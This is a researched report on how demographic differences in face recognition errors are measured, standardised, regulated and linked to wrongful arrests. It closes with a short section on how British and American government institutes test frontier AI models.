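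### What the ratios leave out

All five measures stay the same if every group's error rate rises a hundredfold. An algorithm with FMRs of 100, 200, 400 and 800 in 100,000 would get the same scores as the one in the example, although impostors in every group would succeed a hundred times as often. *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* (Vemury and Howard, 2022) gives the extreme case of an algorithm that declares every pair of faces a match. Its FMR is 100% for every group, so it counts as perfectly fair even though it is useless.

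The measures also stay the same if the groups swap error rates. NIST's charts for one Innovatrics algorithm show an FMR of about one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65 and one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35. The ratio, about 220, doesn't show that the high rate is for elderly women, which a pensions office would want to know. NIST's web page partly makes up for this with extra columns that compare particular groups, such as women with men, people over 65 with people aged 20 to 35, and people born in East Africa or in East or South Asia with people born in Eastern Europe.

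Ratios become unstable when the best rate is close to zero. Suppose the tester has 100,000 independent comparisons for the group whose true FMR is 1 in 100,000. The expected number of false matches is one, but the tester will see none about 37% of the time, one about 37% of the time and two about 18% of the time. If the worst measured rate is 8 in 100,000, the ratio of worst to best is 8 with one false match, 4 with two and undefined with none. The geometric mean has the same weakness, since a zero rate for any group makes the mean zero. The arithmetic mean and the Gini coefficient can still be used as long as at least one group has an error.

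Dividing people into more groups makes this worse. If an algorithm treated 50 groups identically and the tester expected ten false matches in each, chance alone would give some groups four or fewer and others 16 or more. In most such tests, the ratio of the highest count to the lowest would be four or more.

When error rates are small, the ratio between two groups' rates can mislead even if the tester measures them precisely. Suppose algorithm P fails to match 0.01% of one group and 0.1% of another, while algorithm Q fails on 2% and 3%. P's ratio is 10 and Q's is 1.5, yet P fails much less often for both groups. NIST discussed this problem in its draft but did not find a measure that handled everything well.

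The Gini coefficient can be low even when one group has a much higher error rate than the others. If 49 groups have an FMR of 1 in 100,000 and the fiftieth has an FMR of 10 in 100,000, the coefficient is only about 0.15, well below the 0.38 of the four-group example. The ratio of the worst rate to the geometric mean is 9.5. A buyer whose customers include many people from the fiftieth group should look at this ratio, and ideally at that group's own rate.

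Developers can choose which comparison to advertise. In 2022 Corsight AI announced that its algorithm had equal false match rates for black and white men and women. In NIST's results for that July, the algorithm's highest false match rate for any group was 20.63 times the geometric mean. Both can be true because NIST's groups include many people who are neither black nor white and many age bands that the announcement did not mention.

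### Attempts to combine both errors

Some researchers wanted to go further and put false matches and false non-matches into one figure. Tiago de Freitas Pereira and a colleague named Marcel, of the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, proposed the Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR) in *Fairness in Biometrics* (2020). Like NIST in 2019, they insisted on one threshold for everybody. At that threshold, A is the largest difference in FMR between any two groups, B is the largest difference in the false non-match rate (FNMR), and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how much the user cares about false matches:

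FDR = 1 − (α × A + (1 − α) × B)

An FDR of 1 means the groups have the same error rates. The researchers applied the measure to four face verification systems and three collections of photographs and found some difference by sex and race in every system. They also warned that the FDR does not measure accuracy.

Its weakness is that the two differences it combines can differ greatly in size. Suppose the four groups in the example have FNMRs of 1%, 1%, 2% and 2%. A is then 7 in 100,000, or 0.00007, and B is 0.01. With equal weights, the FDR is 0.995, and nearly all of the shortfall from 1 comes from the false non-matches. If the worst FMR rose a hundredfold, to 800 in 100,000, the FDR would fall only to 0.991. For the two differences in the original example to count equally, α would have to be about 0.993, which few people would guess.

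NIST's scientists proposed the Inequity Rate in March 2021. It uses ratios instead of differences:

IR = (worst FMR ÷ best FMR)^α × (worst FNMR ÷ best FNMR)^(1 − α)

With equal weights, the example gives the square root of 8 × 2, which is 4. Ratios put the two types of error on a similar scale, so a hundredfold rise in the worst FMR multiplies the Inequity Rate by ten. But the rate has no upper limit and cannot be calculated when any group has no errors. NIST's 2022 report added a version that replaces the lowest error rate with the geometric mean of the groups' rates. This reduces the example's result to 2 and makes the measure less sensitive to a single group whose error rate is low by chance, but it still cannot be calculated if a group's error rate is zero.

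Howard and colleagues set out three conditions for a usable measure. Both errors should contribute in a way that people can follow at realistic error rates, the scale should have recognisable reference points, and the formula should work when a group has no errors. They found that neither the FDR nor the Inequity Rate met all three. Their own proposal was the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE), a weighted average of the corrected Gini coefficients:

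GARBE = α × G(FMR) + (1 − α) × G(FNMR)

The four groups have coefficients of 0.51 for false matches and 0.22 for false non-matches, so with equal weights GARBE is 0.37. GARBE runs from 0 to 1, and 0 is best. It avoids the main mathematical faults of its predecessors, but it also needs a weight, as they did, and the average can hide what a buyer needs to know. With equal weights, an algorithm with coefficients of 0.7 for false matches and 0.1 for false non-matches scores 0.4, the same as one with 0.4 for both.

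The right weight depends on how face recognition is used. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a slide deck last updated in December 2025, describes a pharmacist who uses it to unlock prescription drugs. Almost everyone who tries is authorized, and a false match may give a thief access. At a football stadium that searches for banned people, almost nobody in the crowd is on the list, so the people falsely matched are bystanders. No single published weight could suit both uses, and a figure calculated for one could be misleading for the other.

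GARBE also needs an accuracy figure beside it. Howard and colleagues suggested discarding any algorithm if another is at least as good on both accuracy and fairness and better on one of them. The remaining algorithms form the Pareto frontier. This rule cut the field in NIST's 2019 results from about 127 algorithms to nine. Among the nine, Intellifusion's algorithm had an FNMR of 0.38% and a GARBE of 0.37, while Didglobal's was more accurate but had less evenly distributed errors, with an FNMR of 0.22% and a GARBE of 0.54. A buyer choosing between them has to decide how many more false rejections to accept in return for a more even distribution of errors. No formula can make that decision, but with only nine candidates, the buyer can read the full charts for each.

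Howard and colleagues could run this comparison only because NIST had published error rates for 126 algorithms, each at a single threshold, for eight groups defined by race and sex. The rates were in charts, so the researchers copied the numbers out by hand and released the file. This is good evidence that outsiders used the test to study measurement itself, and that NIST made this work harder than necessary by publishing the rates as charts.

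### What the international standard adopted

The International Organization for Standardization and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, registered a project on demographic differences in August 2020. The first four drafts received 47, 68, 101 and 93 comments. They published the standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups*, in October 2024.

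For two groups, the standard uses the difference and the ratio between their error rates. If one group's FMR is 1% and the other's is 3%, the difference is two percentage points and the ratio is three. For more than two groups, it uses the Gini coefficient and the worst rate divided by the geometric mean, and it treats false positives and false negatives separately. Measures that combine the two appear only in an "informative" annex, which testers don't have to use to comply with the standard. Vemury and Howard had called the combined measures deprecated in an earlier slide.

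NIST's slides say the standard mandates the geometric mean ratio and the Gini coefficient, while *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a study of face comparison by general AI models, notes that the standard does not prescribe a single fairness number. These descriptions are consistent because the standard specifies how to calculate each measure but leaves testers with several numbers instead of one verdict. That was sensible, because a combined figure can easily hide the error that matters.

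It also requires testers to address uncertainty, sample size, who was in the test and how the owner sets the threshold, none of which a summary number can show. It gives no guidance on finding the causes of a difference.

The standard covers differences in similarity scores as well as in errors. *Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition* (2023) argued that error rates depend only on the few pairs on the wrong side of the threshold, and proposed measures based on the scores of all pairs. Such measures could warn a system's owner that one group's scores are so close to the threshold that a small change in it would produce many errors, but they are less informative about the errors people experience today.

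It is not obvious who deserves credit for the standard. Its editors, Yevgeniy Sirotin and John Howard, worked at the Maryland laboratory and had helped to devise GARBE, as Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved* and their own paper show. The Gini coefficient reached the standard through their work, while the geometric mean ratio seems to owe more to NIST. Use in other fields is better evidence that the methods are worth having, and *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024) provides some. It applied GARBE and similar measures to software that recognises speakers by voice, the field from which the face testers had once taken ideas. By early 2025, however, ISO/IEC had already marked the standard for revision.

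### How a gallery magnifies a differential

Some readers of NIST's 2019 study asked why false match rates of one in 10,000 should matter. NIST replied that the risk of a false match grows with the size of the gallery. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a paper from June 2022, sets out the arithmetic.

Assume that a search consists of N separate comparisons and that the person is not in the gallery. The chance that none of them gives a false match is (1 − FMR)^N, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is:

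FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

If a gallery holds 10,000 people and the FMR is one in a million for group A and one in 100,000 for group B, the FPIR is about 1.0% for A and 9.5% for B. These are the shares of searches for people not in the gallery that would produce a false match. The ratio between the groups is still close to ten, but the absolute gap grows from 0.0009 percentage points in FMR to 8.5 in FPIR.

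With a million people in the gallery, the formula gives 63% for A and almost 100% for B. The two rates look closer together only because each search counts once, however many wrong people it returns. On average, a search returns one wrong candidate for A and ten for B. A sensible owner would change the threshold for a gallery that large.

This version of the formula assumes that everyone in the gallery is equally likely to cause a false match. Real galleries are mixed, and people are falsely matched mostly with others of their own group. NIST credits the extension to mixed galleries to a 2021 presentation by Sirotin and colleagues. For group i, the tester uses the FMR between group i and each group j, and the number nⱼ of people from group j in the gallery:

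FPIRᵢ = 1 − (1 − FMRᵢ₁)^n₁ × (1 − FMRᵢ₂)^n₂ × …

NIST's slides use a hypothetical gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software falsely matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons, two different men once in ten million, and never a woman with a man. The FPIR is about 18% for women and 0.8% for men. If police search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery, about 181 of the 189 searches that return a false match will be for women, although women make up a fifth of the gallery. If the gallery held 80,000 women and 20,000 men, the FPIR would be 55% for women and 0.2% for men, with the same software at the same threshold.

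The number of false matches in a group therefore depends on the algorithm, how many of the group's members are in the gallery, and how often the agency searches for them. A police force that arrests and searches for members of one group more than others will produce more false matches in that group, even if the algorithm's false match rate is the same for every group.

#### When the formula fails

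The formula works only for software that searches by making N independent comparisons. NIST says most search algorithms do, but a significant minority do not. Some adjust the scores to the gallery, as a few developers' algorithms appeared to do in 2019. Others arrange the templates in a graph and follow links between similar faces, so they never compare the probe with every template. For both kinds, a tester has to run real searches.

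Ordinary software can also produce comparisons that aren't independent. If a gallery contains ten photographs of a woman who resembles the person in the probe, they will probably all score high or all score low. Treating them as ten separate chances of a false match would overestimate the share of searches that produce one.

NIST now runs real searches by group, using a gallery of 727,975 border photographs of 349,746 people and 858,098 search photographs from application offices. The eight groups are men and women from each of Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that searches for Eastern European women have an FPIR of 0.2%.

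NIST's slides highlight one result in which the FPIR for East Asian women was about 200 times that for Eastern European women, and around 40% of searches with East Asian women's photos returned a wrong person. Part of the difference arose because the gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women. To adjust for this, NIST divides a group's FPIR by the number of its members in the gallery and calls the result the implied FMR. This reduces the 200-fold difference to about 60-fold. For West African women, the adjustment increases the difference. The gallery had only 10,675 of them, so a 19-fold difference in FPIR that NIST also highlights becomes about 50-fold in implied FMR.

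NIST's slides also show a result in which no group's FPIR was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Agencies that can choose their supplier can therefore avoid most of the problem. Those that already have the software can follow NIST's advice and set the threshold based on the group with the most false positives, though they will then miss more people from every group.

### Whether the differentials have shrunk since 2019

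Biometric Update reported in 2022 that bias in face recognition had decreased as developers focused on it, citing NIST's latest results. The article gave no earlier value on the same measure, and its figures suggest that false matches were still very uneven across groups. The worst group's FMR ranged from about 6 to more than 300 times the geometric mean, depending on the algorithm. For false non-matches, nearly all the ratios were between 1 and 2.

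By March 2025 NIST's web page had the full set of measures for verification and the date each developer submitted its algorithm. To measure false matches, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 3 in 100,000 and compares photographs of people of the same sex, age band and region of birth. For false non-matches, it uses a stricter threshold and ordinary airport pictures, and compares groups only by region of birth.

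The September 2026 results are the best recent data on the industry. Biometric Update calculated a median Gini coefficient of 0.62 for false matches. At that value, the rates of two groups picked at random differ on average by 1.24 times the mean rate. The lowest coefficient was 0.25, which corresponds to an average difference of half the mean rate. The article gives the overall FMR as 3 in 10,000, which is probably an error, because NIST's page gives 3 in 100,000.

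The groups with the most false matches were much the same as in 2019:

| Characteristic | Group most often worst off | Share of algorithms | Group most often best off | Share of algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region of birth | West Africa | 97.3% | Eastern Europe | 86.9% |
| Sex | Women | 98.8% | Men | 95.6% |
| Age | 65 to 99 | 98.2% | 35 to 50 | 71.1% |

These shares measure how often a group ranked last or first, so they would be the same if every gap had halved. But they show that few developers have eliminated the pattern.

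Greater accuracy has not made error rates more equal across groups. In September 2026, the newest algorithms from ROC and SenseTime entered the top five on two kinds of border photograph with Gini coefficients of 0.68 and 0.73, both worse than the median. Innovatrics, which tied for first place on mugshots, had a coefficient of 0.55.

These figures are not directly comparable with older ones. The two algorithms that Howard and colleagues singled out from the 2019 results had lower GARBE scores, 0.37 and 0.54, but this is not evidence that fairness has got worse since. Those scores included false non-matches, which vary less between groups, and covered eight groups of Americans in mugshots instead of 50 groups from five regions. Converting the geometric mean ratios of 2022 into Gini coefficients would also require the underlying error rates.

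A sound comparison would sort the algorithms in NIST's table by submission date and use one measure, with the same photographs and the same overall FMR. It would also follow individual developers from version to version, since the average could improve just because companies with weak algorithms stopped entering. Neither of Biometric Update's articles does this. In its December 2025 slides, NIST says only that some developers have addressed the differentials since 2019 and that leading algorithms still generally distribute errors unevenly. This is reasonable evidence that some companies have made progress, but not that the differentials have fallen in general.

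It is harder to establish whether NIST caused the progress. The main argument that it did is that it gave developers an incentive to improve. NIST named the developers, gave each a score that customers could sort by, and said in 2019 that it would report results in a way that encouraged equal false positive rates. Corsight's announcement shows that at least one company thought the scores worth advertising, but not that the company changed its software because of them.

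In the same years, proposed laws and press coverage of bias also gave developers reasons to narrow the gaps, regardless of what NIST published, and larger and more varied training sets may have narrowed them as a side effect. The 2019 study cannot have caused some of the best results, because the algorithms from NEC, Idemia and Yitu that did well in it were finished before NIST published it. NIST had, however, been releasing smaller demographic results for verification since 2017.

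NIST could test whether its table has influenced developers by looking at groups the table leaves out. American Indians had the highest false match rates on mugshots in 2019, but the current table sorts people by region of birth and covers only Eastern Europe, East and South Asia, and East and West Africa. NIST has the mugshots it would need to measure American Indians' rates again. If the gaps between the table's regions have narrowed while American Indians' rates have stayed the same, the table is a likely cause. If rates have fallen for everyone, better training data is at least as good an explanation.

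## 2020 to 2026: what the scores told buyers, police and lawmakers

NIST publishes error rates but leaves others to decide which are good enough, and Virginia did so by law. In 2021 its legislature barred local and campus police from buying face recognition unless a statute expressly authorised it, and in 2022 it replaced the ban with conditions. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) called Virginia the first state to require a NIST evaluation of the systems its police use.

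### Virginia's pass mark

The section of the Code of Virginia titled *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* required an algorithm to achieve "at least 98 percent true positives" on one or more relevant datasets in a NIST report and to show "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Vendors had to submit their results from NIST's tests every year to prove that they still complied.

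A true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. NIST reports verification results at a fixed false match rate, but the law did not say which rate to use. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) listed approved algorithms, each of which had reached 98% on at least five of NIST's verification datasets or at least three of its search datasets. For searches, the department used results at "R=1, T=0", which count a search as correct if the right person ranks first, with no threshold applied. That setting makes every algorithm's false positive rate 100%, so an algorithm could qualify through the search test however many false positives it produced at a working threshold.

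The pass mark was also low. It allowed a miss rate of 2%, about ten times the best rate on mugshots in 2026 and close to the 2.5% that NIST now accepts from newcomers to its search test. The directive gave no figure for "minimal" variation between groups and no way to measure it.

The law expired on 1 July 2026, according to the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026). The code section on campus police, *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, no longer mentions NIST and again forbids them to buy the technology without express authorisation.

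Washington State had taken a different approach in 2020. It required companies that supply face recognition to government agencies to open their software to independent testing, so outsiders could test the product an agency had actually bought. If a test found material unfair differences between groups, the company had 90 days to produce and carry out a plan to reduce them.

### When the score belongs to other software

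Virginia directed each police force to confirm with its vendor that it was running the algorithm that had passed, but this can be hard to establish. The Virginia State Police (2024) reported using version 014 of Rank One's algorithm inside a DataWorks Plus product, and said that routine maintenance updated the algorithm automatically. An update may well improve the software, but NIST's published score then applies to an earlier version. The police cited NIST's verification results from August 2023 as evidence of quality, but verification is the wrong task because they use the software to search a gallery.

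Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept launches facial recognition program under strict oversight* described another Virginia department that used Clearview AI's software through an account with LexisNexis Risk Solutions. A police chief with this arrangement has to ask one company about software made by another.

The Police National Database, a shared store of custody photographs that British police search, ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec said its upgrades since 5.5 had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The police could therefore have learned little about their own version from a good test result for Cognitec's newest algorithm.

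Sometimes the quoted score is for a different company's algorithm. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* found that a figure quoted in connection with Essex Police's cameras, which use Corsight's algorithm, came from a test of NEC's.

Vendors' advertising has encouraged this kind of confusion. FaceFirst, which sold face recognition to police in San Diego County, advertised an identification rate above 95%. The figure came from a 2006 test, and the company's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Advertised ranks also need checking, since a vendor may place first in NIST's tables by 0.01 percentage points, on one kind of photograph, in one month.

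### Where the error entered in wrongful arrests

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. According to the Royal Examiner, they had sent the shop's security camera images to the Michigan State Police, whose software returned his expired driving licence photo as a possible match. Williams had been nowhere near the shop. According to accounts of the evidence in his lawsuit, his photo was only ninth on the list of possible matches, and a human examiner chose it.

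Detroit police then showed a set of photos to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the video, and she picked out Williams. The software had suggested Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and anyone comparing his photo with the video would be likely to notice the same resemblance, so her choice did not independently confirm the match. When Williams settled his lawsuit in 2024, Detroit agreed to stop making arrests based only on a face recognition result, or on a photo line-up that followed directly from one.

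In 2019, a suspect in Woodbridge, New Jersey, handed officers a forged driving licence. Police ran a face recognition search with the photo on it, which led them to arrest Nijeer Parks. He had been about 30 miles away at the time, and he spent ten days in jail. Licence photos are usually easier to match than camera footage, so poor picture quality is a less likely explanation for the mistaken match. Parks said in his lawsuit that police had fingerprints and DNA from the scene that pointed to somebody else.

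No one could have predicted either arrest from NIST's scores. Both followed investigative searches, which return candidates even if the thief is not in the database. The arrests happened because people treated a candidate as a suspect and did not look hard enough for other evidence.

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The man, Robert Dillon, was accused of trying to lure a child from a restaurant about 300 miles from his home. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) describes his lawsuit. According to the lawsuit, an officer used his phone to photograph the security video on a screen. The pictures were low-resolution, and the suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned from the camera. Police never asked the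 restaurant who had placed the suspect's online order, and a search of licence plate readers did not find Dillon's cars in the town.

In Reno, a casino's face recognition system matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger's driving licence had his own photo and a different name from the banned man's, but a police officer arrested him, suspecting that he had an accomplice at the department that issues licences, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened. The software had reportedly rated the match "100 percent" certain, but a similarity score cannot establish certainty.

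Written policies have not always prevented such arrests. Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles from her home, after a search with Clearview's software. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, she alleges in her lawsuit that the state's policy forbade officers to rely on a match alone. Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud in 2024, makes a similar claim about that department's policy.

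In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported his ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Virginia's law had gone further by barring police from citing matches in the sworn statements they use to obtain warrants, while letting defendants use a match as evidence of innocence. Rules like these work however accurate the software is. Clearview had an algorithm on Virginia's approved list in 2025, so requiring a high score would not necessarily have stopped police from using the software in Lipps's case.

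### How often human reviewers are wrong

Police forces usually describe human review as the safeguard against false matches. Grother and colleagues cited studies in which people were poor at comparing faces, even with no time limit, and their accuracy varied widely. It also depended on their own demographic group and that of the people in the photos.

The psychologist David White and colleagues published the most relevant experiment in 2015. They took candidate lists from software that screens passport applications for fraud and asked people whether each list included the person they were looking for. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who did this work every day were no better. Specially trained facial examiners beat both groups by 20 percentage points, so training can help, but experience alone apparently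 did not.

The reviewer's task is hard because the software has already removed the easy cases. A reviewer can usually tell two random strangers apart at once, but a search of millions of photos returns the strangers who look most like the suspect. Better software may make the task harder when the suspect is not in the database, because it finds closer lookalikes.

Reviewers may also be swayed by the algorithm's answer. Researchers at the Maryland laboratory that tests for the Department of Homeland Security gave volunteers pairs of faces to compare, sometimes with what they said was an algorithm's decision. The volunteers' judgements shifted towards that decision. A detective who sees a figure beside a face, such as the "93 percent" in the police report on Dillon, is in a similar position.

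### Trials with volunteers and cameras

The same laboratory runs trials that cover more of a working system. In 2020 it had 582 volunteers use cameras designed for places such as airports, and tested 60 combinations of camera and matching algorithm. The median combination identified about 93% of people without masks, and the best identified all of them. With masks, the median was 77% and the best was 96%. These rates also reflect the camera's failures to take a proper photo, which NIST's tests on stored photos cannot measure.

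In an earlier trial, researchers photographed 363 volunteers with eleven camera systems and used one algorithm to compare all the pictures. People with darker skin tended to get lower scores when compared with their own photos, but the size of the effect varied with the camera and was almost negligible for the most accurate system. A trial with a few hundred people can measure missed matches fairly well, but not false matches as rare as one in a million.

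In Britain, the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (2023), the country's measurement institute, to test NEC's algorithm for three uses: live cameras in the street, searches after a crime, and checks by an officer with a phone. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, a police summary, reported no variation between groups in the last two uses. For live cameras, it reported that the differences were not statistically significant at some settings.

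### The Police National Database

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec version that the database used and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The test gallery contained about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photos, divided equally between men and women from three ethnic groups. The laboratory searched it with photographs of 401 people, mostly actors, extras and teenage police cadets, collected in 2022 for the test of NEC's algorithm. It ran 3,513 searches for people in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not.

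Without a threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The next table shows the results when the laboratory applied one. The last four columns break down the false positives by the group of the person in the search photo.

| Threshold | Enrolled people found | False positives, all | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
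| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

The Home Office said that at the setting police used, the algorithm found the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the gallery. It added that the algorithm was more likely to return wrong people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". In the table, a success rate above 99% requires a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At 0.80, one in ten searches for a black woman outside the gallery returned a wrong match, and the rate rises steeply at lower thresholds. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test gallery, which would tend to produce more false positives at the same threshold.

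A false positive harms the person in the database whom the software wrongly returns, not the person in the search photo, though both are usually from the same demographic group. To estimate who would be wrongly returned, the National Physical Laboratory reweighted its searches to match police arrests. White men made up 69% of those arrests but only 29% of the people wrongly returned at the top of the list at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men made up 7% of the arrests and 27% of the people wrongly returned, and black women 1% and 9%. The true imbalance is probably smaller, because a real database contains a larger share of white men than the test gallery did.

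#### What a match is worth

The chance that a match is right depends on both these error rates and how often the person police are looking for is in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches at a threshold of 0.80. If 500 of the people they are looking for are enrolled, they will get about 495 correct matches and 14 searches that return only a wrong person, so 97% of the matches are right. If only 50 are enrolled, they will get about 50 correct matches and 26 wrong ones, so 66% are right. With the same 50 people enrolled and a threshold of 0.70, 14% of the matches are right.

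A similarity score cannot reflect this, even when the software displays it as a percentage. A police force could estimate the missing number from its own records, but only if it followed up its searches and recorded which ones led to the right person.

#### The threshold that police rejected

Given the table, the obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered this in 2024, after early results showed the bias, but reversed the decision a month later. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained about getting fewer potential suspects.

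The forces had a reason to complain, since some of the lost matches must have been correct. But the laboratory's results suggest that most of them were wrong, if the search photos were good. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 would have lost correct matches for only about 2% of enrolled people and removed nearly all the false positives. The loss could be much larger with blurred photos, which the laboratory had not tested.

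The Home Office published the results in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had learned of them only the week before, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that police could use at settings with no significant variation between groups. It also said police were confident that training and manual review protected the public from the bias. The National Physical Laboratory's test excluded human review, so its results do not support that confidence. The Home Office has asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter.

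### Photographs that do not resemble police work

British police usually search with pictures from security cameras, phones, dashboards, doorbells or social media. The laboratory's search photos were sharp, showed the whole face and had about 200 pixels between the eyes, so the success rate of over 99% was measured on an easier task than the one police face. The earlier finding that NEC's algorithm treated all groups alike in searches after a crime is also weaker than it sounds, because it came from the same set of volunteers' photographs, and when nearly every search succeeds, success rates can't differ much between groups.

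NIST's demographic study also left out surveillance pictures. NIST answers this criticism by advising owners to test the software on their own images, perhaps with the help of a testing laboratory. This is good advice for a border agency, which has millions of photographs with verified names, but it is hard for a police force to follow because the police do not know who is in most of their search photos. They could use solved cases, but these would overstate the software's accuracy, since a case is more likely to be solved if the search found the right person. A fair test needs pictures of people the tester can already identify, taken with the kinds of cameras police rely on. Few local forces could afford such a test, but a national laboratory could run it for all of them.

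The National Academies' 2024 report on facial recognition identified similar gaps. It recommended that NIST continue its tests and that the federal government develop standards for police use, including a minimum quality for search photos and training for the people who review results. A minimum quality rule could have stopped the search that led to Dillon, whatever algorithm the police used. The report also noted that accuracy would not settle every concern.

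### How much difference is too much

In 2019 NIST found that there was no numerical limit on how large a difference between groups is tolerable, and the main laws and standards since then have not set one. Virginia required "minimal" variation, and Washington referred to "material" differences. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias and reduce it, but sets no limit. The international standard of 2024 gives a method for calculating a difference, but no threshold for when it is too large. An individual agency may have written a limit into a contract.

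In notes for prosecutors, the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council summarised the 2022 law as requiring 98% true positives "across all demographic groups", but the state code contains no such requirement. The stricter rule in the notes would have capped every group's miss rate at 2%, so no two groups' miss rates could have differed by more than two percentage points. It would still have ignored false positives, which vary far more between groups.

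The National Physical Laboratory calls a system equitable if its results do not differ between groups, if the differences are not statistically significant, or if they have no real consequence for the people affected. A small test makes the second condition easier to meet, because it will find fewer significant differences. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory judged the differences in false positives too small to assess as significant. Yet the published rates imply that about seven of the roughly nine false positives were in searches for black women. Those seven may all have come from one or two women with many lookalikes in the gallery, or they may reflect a real difference that 401 volunteers were too few to establish. The third condition is closer to what matters, but somebody has to decide which consequences are acceptable.

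Lawmakers could set a ceiling on the error rate for every group, which would be easier to justify than a limit on the ratio between groups. If they had allowed false positives in no more than 1% of any group's searches of the laboratory's gallery, only one of the table's five thresholds, 0.90, would have passed. At that threshold the software missed 17% of the black men who were in the gallery and 1% of the Asian men, so a ceiling on false positives alone would have left a large difference in misses. Ceilings of, say, 1% on false positives and 5% on misses would have ruled out this version of the software at all five thresholds.

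## 2023 to 2026: how governments test frontier AI models

In late 2023, the British and American governments each set up an institute to test frontier AI models. NIST had by then been testing face recognition for more than twenty years. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. The American institute, the US AI Safety Institute, was part of NIST from the start. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

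CAISI's work changed along with its name. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. CAISI must also assess how capable American and "adversary" systems are, how widely people use foreign AI, and whether foreign governments could exert influence through it. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first such comparison and quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". The scores may be sound, but they come from a department that openly wants American AI to win.

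### Testing by agreement

Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. The 2026 agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, so testers need a version without them to find out what the model can do.

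AISI also gets access to some models before launch. It has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the US government the results of their own safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. As written, the European Union's AI Act goes further, because it lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself and fine a developer that refuses access.

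### CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro to find out how far the Chinese company's newest model was behind the best American ones. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, so CAISI (2026) needed no agreement with DeepSeek. CAISI ran the model on cloud servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check the set-up.

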